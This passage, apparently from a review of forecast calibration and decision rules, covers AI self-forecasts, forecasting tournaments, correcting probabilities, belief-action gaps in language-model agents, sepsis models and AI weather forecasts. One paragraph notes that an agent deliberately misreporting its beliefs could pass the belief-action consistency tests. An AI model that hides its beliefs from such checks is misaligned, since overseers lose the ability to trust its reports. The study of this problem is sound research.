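The forecasts were more useful for ranking. Their AUROC was 71%, meaning that a randomly chosen settled conjecture had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsettled one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Random forecasts would score 50%. A mathematician with time for only 17 conjectures could have found 4 of the 9 successes by taking the 17 with the highest forecasts. But the ranking may be only a little better than chance, because there were only nine successes and some came from the same argument. Even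 if the successes were independent, a standard formula gives the AUROC a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Part of the overconfidence is probably a case of the optimizer's curse. The model listed only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, and overestimated conjectures were more likely to make the list. Forecasts for a list drawn up by someone else might be less inflated. The study also covers only one model and one field, with no forecasts below 50%.

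### Forecasting world events

AI systems have a much better record on questions about elections, companies and economies. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments for AI systems and has a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares that team with a team of the ten best AI systems. A negative score means the professionals did better.

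| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is well within the range of chance. The professionals still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08.

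Metaculus bases these scores on 100 times the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. A team that forecast 61.7% for events that happen 10.3% of the time would lose about 58 points per question to a team that forecast 10.3%. The ten best systems therefore cannot have been nearly as overconfident in their forecasts as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was about its proofs. But the scores do not measure calibration directly, because a slightly overconfident team can make up for it with better information.

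The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

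Critics ask how much of this skill belongs to the AI systems. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, against those prices. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after allowing for the number of tests. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the price, which is a good guide. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million questions, which found that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, despite systematic errors in some important areas.

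Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly objects that a system tied to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. Copying market prices cannot explain all of the AI systems' performance, because ForecastBench also generates questions from data series such as economic statistics, which have no market price. In an early ranking on those questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

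### Why a model's own success is harder to forecast

The forecasting tournaments test whole systems, which developers can improve between rounds, whereas researchers studying self-assessment usually took the first number that a single model gave. The main tournament in Metaculus' *FutureEval* repeats every four months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the top system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, searches for current information, gathers forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final forecast.

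World events also tend to have a usable base rate. Forecasts of next quarter's inflation can draw on decades of data, but an open conjecture has no comparable record. A model's past successes are a poor guide to future ones, because the next version will have different abilities. And much of a task's difficulty becomes clear only during the work. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible first step as if it were most of a proof. Its one 90% forecast was for a problem that reduced to a set of inequalities it failed to prove.

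The subject of the question is only part of the explanation, though. Models that answered the life-expectancy questions without lengthy reasoning were badly overconfident, even though those questions were about the world. The five models that bet on English football were also less accurate than the bookmakers. The good record belongs mainly to specialised systems built for forecasting. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems match the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far performance drops on others, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

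### Where the overconfidence comes from

A language model first learns to predict text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the ECE by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

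They then showed each model an answer, either as its own reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be right. For identically worded answers, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Presenting every answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining. The six models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the effect may differ in the leading models.

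Grading may be another cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering then earns on average

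p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p > t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model does best to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This works like the grower's threshold, with the penalty in place of the lost crop.

The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It explains less well why a model reports 98% when asked for a probability, since ordinary grading ignores that number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to work suggesting that a more direct cause is the reward models used in training, which often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct.

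### Training for honest probabilities

Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward honest forecasts, and developers can use one as a training reward. For example, a model that reports confidence *q* could earn 1 minus the squared difference between *q* and the outcome.

If this reward is used alone, a model can earn the full 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0%. Adding a bonus of 1 for each right answer fixes this, because an honest attempt then always earns more on average than a deliberate mistake. The bonus does not depend on *q*, so reporting the true chance is still best. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2022 work by Stephanie Lin and others, in which further training taught a language model to state probabilities that correlated well with its accuracy. The method needs many tasks with known outcomes, which are scarce for open research problems.

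### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Users who cannot retrain a model can recalibrate its forecasts on past cases. Temperature scaling alone would not be enough for the mathematics forecasts, because they were all at 50% or more and it cannot move a probability past 50%. Users would also have to shift the log-odds. Subtracting 2.8 from each forecast's log-odds lowers the average forecast to about 10%, in line with the results. Forecasts near 52% become 6% and those near 82% become 22%, while the actual success rates were 5% and 38%. This correction was fitted to the same 87 results, so testing it would require a new list of conjectures, and users would probably have a newer model by then.

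How a question is asked can matter as much as which model answers it. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 questions whose exact probabilities follow from the information given. One example is the chance of drawing one kind of object from a collection of 800 of that kind and 200 of another. Jev's probabilities were off by 8 points on average when it was asked for the probability that a statement was true, and by 24 points when the same question was a choice between "True" and "False".

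Porcedda proposes that the second format leaves out the probability of "uncertain" and scales up those of "true" and "false". If the shares are 40% true, 23% false and 37% uncertain, dropping the last one turns 40% into 63%. Reversing the calculation halved the average error, to 12 points, but Porcedda fitted the correction to the same questions and describes no test on new ones. The answers fit the explanation but do not prove that Jev works this way.

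The uncertain share also lets the user work with a range. In Porcedda's example, a program must act as if a statement is true, act as if it is false, or defer to a person. The loss is 100 for a wrong action and 45 for deferring.

| Probability that the statement is true | Cost of acting as if true | Cost of acting as if false | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63%, as reported | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act as if true |
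| 40%, after correction | 60 | 40 | 45 | Act as if false |
| 40% to 77%, worst case | 60 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The last row applies maxmin expected utility over a range of probabilities set by the model's own uncertainty. If the true probability is 40%, deferring has an expected loss 5 higher than acting as if the statement is false. If it is 77%, deferring has an expected loss nearly 32 lower than acting as if the statement is false, but acting as if it is true has a lower loss than either.

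A range is easier to get right than a single number, because a wide enough range always contains the true value. Porcedda's accuracy measure counts a range as exactly right whenever the true probability lies inside it, and the ranges were 29 points wide on average, so the median accuracy of 97.8% for ranges cannot be compared with the 77.1% for Jev's original probabilities. Wide ranges also lead to more deferrals, each of which takes up a person's time. If deferring cost 65 instead of 45, the program would follow the worst-case rule by acting as if the statement were true, as it did with the uncorrected 63%.

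## Whether people and AI agents act on the probabilities they have

Even an accurate probability is of little use if the person or program making the choice does not apply it as the rule requires. Experiments have found that both people and language models depart from the rules, and the cause varies. The chooser may hold a wrong belief, have unstated preferences, or misapply the rule.

### How people weight a probability

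Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between uncertain options, not how they should choose. It proposes that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight w(p) instead of its probability *p*. A standard formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is somewhat below 1, low probabilities get weights above their actual values and high ones get weights below them. At 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a probability of 6% gets a weight of 12%, and one of 90% gets a weight of 79%. A grower who weights probabilities this way, but values money in proportion to its amount, treats a 6% chance of losing the crop as a loss of 12, so pays 10 to protect it. The probability at which the grower finds protection worthwhile falls from 10%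 to about 4.5%.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to offset this weighting by replacing each calibrated probability with one that, once weighted, would roughly equal the original. A 6% chance of frost, for example, would appear as about 2%. They tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, and 175 who acted as loan officers. Each person judged 20 cases using one version of the forecasts.

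Calibration cut the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008 but barely changed how closely people's ratings followed the forecasts. Adding the prospect-theory correction produced the highest correlation between ratings and forecasts in both tasks. The differences were statistically significant, except against a version of the loan forecasts that had the correction but no calibration. People reported about the same trust in every version of the model except a control with random outcomes.

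A higher correlation does not necessarily mean better decisions. The loan officers earned the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct refusal, and more for a stronger rating. To earn the most on average, they should have given the strongest approval whenever repayment was more likely than not, and the strongest refusal otherwise. The correlation, however, is higher when ratings rise gradually with the forecast. The rain task did not specify how much would be lost by cancelling, so there was no correct threshold to compare people's decisions with.

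The correction also assumes that the weighting is a mistake. Buchak's risk-weighted rule can give a 6% chance of frost almost the same weight, but she regards that caution as a legitimate preference, and changing the displayed number would override it. The change would also mislead growers who compare the displayed number with the 10% threshold. They would see a true 12% chance of frost as about 6% and leave the crop unprotected.

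### Showing people when a model may be wrong

Another approach is to tell people how much to trust each prediction. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. Four groups saw the predictions of a model that was right on 32 of the 40, and a fifth group worked without the model.

| Information from the model | Average share correct |
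|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They scored only slightly higher than the 80% that anyone would have scored by copying every one of the model's predictions.

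The researchers had chosen the model's eight errors so that four came with low confidence and a poor record on similar cases, and four came with misleadingly high figures. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either figure followed the model less often on the errors with low figures and more often on the errors with high ones. People were therefore using the figures, which helped or harmed them depending on whether the figures were accurate.

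In the original data, the record on similar cases made people more likely to follow the model when it was wrong but confident, and its results did not differ significantly from those of ordinary confidence figures. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which some of the same researchers apply the result to doctors, therefore claims more than those data support when it describes the record as especially valuable in such cases.

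### Answering without knowing

An answer can affect the user's judgment much more when it comes with no indication of its reliability. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model that the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

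In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested paying people 10 cents for a right answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and giving nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
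|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, with payment reminders | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, with payment reminders | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people ask the AI for help less often and improved their accuracy when the AI was available, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the experiment with reminders, under the payment rule, people with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

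Participants in the first experiment with payment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The payment rule made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeded 50%. People with AI reported an average confidence of 74, so answering nearly every question was consistent with their beliefs. Their mistake was overconfidence, since only 17% of their responses were correct.

People without AI made a different mistake. They answered 79% of the questions, but their average confidence was 38, so their confidence can have been 50 or more on at most 75% of them. If their ratings are read as probabilities, some of those answers were bad bets by their own estimates.

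Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants did not know that, and relying on an assistant that is usually right can be reasonable. The experiments show that people did not detect unreliable advice, but not how often people should decline to answer when the advice is good.

### Where an AI agent's loss comes from

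If an AI agent reports a 6% chance of frost and protects the crop, it may be acting on a higher probability than it reported, treating frost damage as worse than the grower does, or applying the decision rule incorrectly. Someone who sees only the reported probability and the action can't tell these explanations apart.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) narrow the possibilities in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by stating the costs and using problems whose true probabilities they know. They ask for a probability and an action in separate conversations, then divide the agent's regret into two parts. *Belief loss* is how much more the action implied by the reported probability costs than the best action. The *optimisation residual* is how much more the agent's actual action costs than the one implied by its reported probability. The table shows both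 parts for a night with a 15% chance of frost, when protecting the crop costs 5 less on average than leaving it alone.

| Reported probability | Action | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | leave | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 15% | leave | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6% | protect | 5 | −5 | 0 |

A negative residual means that the agent chose better than its reported probability would suggest.

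In the main test, models saw a table of past cases and had to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new one. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models with high reasoning made no consequential errors. For models that handled these cases perfectly, adding features mainly caused belief loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even in the simplest cases.

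Some of the belief loss may come from how the test was designed. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, but the instructions did not say so. When the researchers recalculated the true probabilities from the particular features present, the measured loss fell.

A residual can arise because a model acts on a different probability from the one it reports, or because it has difficulty applying the costs. To separate these causes, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the action. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the best action, so its earlier residuals probably arose because it had acted on a different probability from the one it reported. Without reasoning, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, which points to difficulty applying the costs.

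Sun and colleagues found that training a model either to report accurate probabilities or to make good decisions did not reliably improve the other skill. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on invented data, hail forecasts, and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but it improved decisions much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the reported probabilities, so, as with other forms of decision-focused training, a user could not rely on those probabilities for another purpose. Mixing the two kinds of training improved both.

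### Testing reported probabilities without knowing the costs

Outside such controlled tests, the loss function a model is acting on may be unknown. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two tests that work for any loss function that depends only on the action and the outcome.

The first test is that the action should reveal nothing more about the outcome once we know the reported probability. Suppose an agent reports an 8% chance of frost every evening but protects the crop only on clear evenings, when frost is more likely. It fails the test because its actions contain information that its reports leave out. The second test is that, as the reported probability rises, the agent should move towards actions that are better if the event happens. If the only choice is whether to protect the crop, the agent should protect it more often when it reports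 a higher chance of frost.

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four medical diagnosis tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted each patient's diagnosis from the model's reported probability, with and without its action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly passed the second test, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and Llama failed it on one task.

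A model can fail the first test without hiding what it knows. The models gave their probabilities and actions in separate conversations, and a model may reason differently in each. If each line of reasoning picks up slightly different evidence, the action will add information to the stated probability even when both answers are honest. But a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass both tests.

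In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed.

Their main experiment tested whether a single number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers to 16 questions. They asked nine models these questions in kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the inferred number ranked held-out answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked once had over 90% of the inferred number's predictive power.

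Some questions stated the same decision in three ways. For the grower's 10% threshold, a model might be told that it should act when the probability is above 10%, that a missed event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that gains 9 if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise. All three imply the same choice for someone who maximises average payoff. Weaker models changed their thresholds with the wording, and often required a higher probability before betting. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Among the three models the researchers compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds.

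### Preferences that nobody stated

Researchers can also infer preferences from choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin and colleagues used the same medical tasks to estimate how heavily each model penalized a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a decision to defer. They treated the models' reported probabilities as their beliefs and found the penalties that best explained their actions. They also asked the models what penalties they were using. The table shows how often each set of penalties, combined with the probabilities, implied the action the model took.

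| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The researchers fitted the inferred costs to the same choices those costs were meant to explain, which gives them an advantage over the reported costs. Even so, the reported costs predicted the models' choices poorly. Stating the desired costs in the prompt usually moved the inferred costs in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.

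Including a probability also changed the inferred costs, and the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. The last column is therefore not enough to show that models choose well once they have the right probability. When the researchers held the costs fixed to predict how much true probabilities would help, their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. When they let the costs change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75. If the costs are not stated, giving a model the probability does not cleanly test whether its belief was the problem.

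### Agents that take many steps

An agent moving through an environment makes a series of decisions, and its beliefs may change as it reasons. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a simple grid world, where the agent had to collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activations and inferred its preferences from its moves. The belief-action gap is how much less value the chosen move has than the best move, given those beliefs and preferences.

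The gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, although the beliefs researchers could decode became less precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still moved towards it. In a smaller sample, its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but the accuracy of its reports about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to infer the preferences. Their preference model predicted 29% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. They also fitted separate preferences before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not strictly on the same scale.

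The evidence that reasoning affects the choice is stronger, because the researchers changed the reasoning directly by adding a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, the added sentence always switched its preference to the suggested move. When that probability was 95% or above, the sentence switched the preference 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases.

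## Whether reliability survives deployment

Even with the right rule, good decisions rely on new cases resembling those used to check the forecasts. Calibration depends on both the model and the population of cases, so it can fail when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. This change is called *distribution shift*. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites 2019 work by Ovadia and others showing that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up, and later evidence that larger models with more training data tend to cope better.

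### What can change

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the mix of cases changes. The model that forecasts an 8% chance of frost every evening is calibrated if clear and overcast evenings are equally common, because frost follows 15% of clear evenings and 1% of overcast ones. In a spring when 80% of evenings are clear, frost follows 12.2% of its forecasts, and a grower who trusts the 8% wrongly leaves the crop unprotected. Reweighting the old records can correct this. If each clear evening counts 1.6 times (80% divided by 50%) and each overcast one 0.4 times, the frequency of frost in the records also comes to 12.2%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the two conditions for such reweighting. The chance of the outcome for given features must be the same as before, and the old records must include every kind of case that now occurs.

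The link between features and outcomes can also change. Suppose the grower's thermometer starts to read 2°C too warm. On an overcast evening when it shows 5°C, the logistic regression still gives a 6% chance of frost, but the air is at 3°C and frost follows about 15% of such evenings. The readings may look ordinary, so the grower would need the outcomes or a second thermometer to detect the fault.

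Reweighting cannot help when an event is more extreme than any in the records, because there are no similar cases to weight. The forecast then depends on how the model extrapolates.

### When only the base rate moves

The easiest change to correct is *label shift*, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines it, the features that go with each outcome stay the same. In a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu but their symptoms are the usual ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an outcome are its base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the features. Only the base rate has changed, so the correction, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives for medical models, is

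new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the old base rate and π₁ the new one. The table applies it to Model A, which was calibrated when frost came on 20% of nights.

| Model A's forecast | True frequency if the base rate falls to 5% | True frequency if it rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| 6% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% |
| 70% | 33% | 86% |

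With a 10% threshold, the grower should stop protecting when the forecast is 20% in the first case and start protecting when it is 6% in the second. Correcting the forecasts saves 1 a night in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

The new base rate is often unknown, but a standard method can estimate it without any new outcomes. It averages the model's forecasts on the new cases, uses that average as the base rate to correct the forecasts, and repeats. If the true rate has risen to 40%, Model A's average forecast is 28%, the next round gives 34%, and the estimates settle at 40%. The estimate is reliable only if the model was calibrated to start with, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes. In the paper's simulation, the estimate got worse as calibration did but was still far closer to the truth than the old rate was.

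Label shift is a doubtful assumption for frost. A cold spring makes the frost-free nights colder too, so their features change along with the base rate.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record-keeping software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside evaluations, including a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and others, found that it performed poorly. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUROC in such studies ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a feature, so it partly identified patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection.

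The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, can adapt to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, using scores recorded after each system began using it. To compare the systems, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

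| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. But even after local adaptation, the same score meant different things in different places, so a hospital that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 could miss many cases that a lower cut-off would catch. A high AUROC did not guarantee useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest, but sepsis is rare there, so four in five flagged patients did not have it. The figures also omit patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and these patients made up 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the system.

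*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of a sepsis model trained on about 250,000 local visits. The model ran for five and a half months on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which standard definition of sepsis was used, and the researchers found no decline in performance over the period. But the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When the researchers treated them as probabilities, the ECE was 0.05 for the definition used in training, under which only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. A doctor who compared such a score directly with a cost-loss threshold would often choose wrongly.

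*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds that other Epic tools also did worse in outside studies than in the company's own. The evidence favours training and checking a model locally. Neither 2026 study measured whether patients fared better because doctors saw the scores.

### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather tests how models handle events outside the range of their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined weather in 2020 that broke the temperature or wind records for its place and calendar month, including 162,751 heat records. The earlier records came from 1979 to 2017, the years on which the AI models had trained. HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF),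 had smaller errors on the record-breaking weather than the AI models at nearly all lead times, although most of the AI models did better on ordinary days. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison was unfair. Each AI model in it gave a single value, and training to minimise squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a heatwave is equally likely to bring 36°C or 42°C, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is 39°C, which is below a record of 40°C. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

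Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, for heat over land in 2022. The table shows the results for record heat.

| Ensemble | Brier score three days ahead, compared with ECMWF's | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% better | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% better | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF, with statistical correction | 14% better | 0.72 | 9–16% |
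| ECMWF, uncorrected | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The AI ensembles were close to calibrated even for record heat, while 48% more records occurred than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble implied. This is strong evidence that record heat does not generally make AI forecasts unreliable. But the evidence covers only one year and one variable, so a grower worried about record cold cannot rely on it.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but they share only 317,268. Against the reconstruction with fewer records, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some hours. The AI models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were hotter than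 every member of the AI ensembles. A forecast can be calibrated for a grid square some 25 km across without being calibrated for a particular location inside it.

Other comparisons from 2026 also disagree. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after recalibration, AI models with single-value forecasts were more informative about extremes than physics-based models in most settings. But Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found ECMWF's uncorrected physics-based ensemble substantially better than its uncorrected AI ensemble at every lead time they studied.

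An AI model may be able to forecast weather that sets a local record if its training data include such weather elsewhere, but a global record is much harder to forecast. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, when the most in the region's training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three AI models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers conclude that the models had learned from those storms, and they found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a model trained without any strong tropical cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones, but a model that had seen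 them in only one ocean could forecast them in another.

### Decisions made on AI forecasts

Better forecast scores do not ensure better decisions. Raeth and Ludwig compared an AI ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based one on simulated decisions about frost, heat and wind power in Europe. Some differences between the models appeared only in the decisions, and the models' ranking could change even between similar tasks. Probabilities also make a forecast useful to more people. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single AI forecast made one day ahead had value only for users whose ratio of cost to loss was between about 0.06 and 0.56. For an AI ensemble, the range was 0.01 to 0.89.

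The largest real example is a government programme in India, which in 2025 sent 38 million farmers weekly probabilities for when the monsoon would reach them. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it. The raw probabilities from one of its AI models were overconfident. At longer lead times, even the calibrated model did not always beat the estimate a farmer could make from historical dates and the fact that the monsoon had not yet arrived. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June, but the chance rises to 42% given that it has not yet come.

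The researchers therefore blended two AI models with a statistical model of what farmers already know. The blend was well calibrated in tests on 2000–2024, leaving out each year in turn, and on 1965–1978. In 2025, when the monsoon paused unusually, its Brier score was about 20% better than that of forecasts based on historical dates. That is a good result for a system in real use, but one season is a small test, and historical dates are an easier benchmark to beat than farmers' own expectations.

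Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports telephone surveys in two states, in which 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions in response to the forecasts. The surveys cannot show what the farmers would have done otherwise. Randomised trials of other forecasts are more convincing, and the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports that farmers changed their behaviour in five out of six.

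Aitken and colleagues argue that changes in farmers' decisions are a better test of a forecast than one season's harvest. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed because of a 30% chance of drought will usually harvest less than with ordinary seed, yet the choice may be right. Their argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast correctly. An overconfident forecast also changes decisions, so the test is reliable only if there is good evidence that the forecast is calibrated.

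### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the monsoon, many outcomes depend on how people respond to the forecast. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route that becomes congested because drivers follow a forecast that it will be the fastest.

Retraining can make matters worse. Suppose the grower records crop damage and trains a new model on those records. Because the heaters protected the crop on the coldest nights, the new model gives a low probability of damage on very cold evenings, and a grower who trusted it would leave the heaters off.

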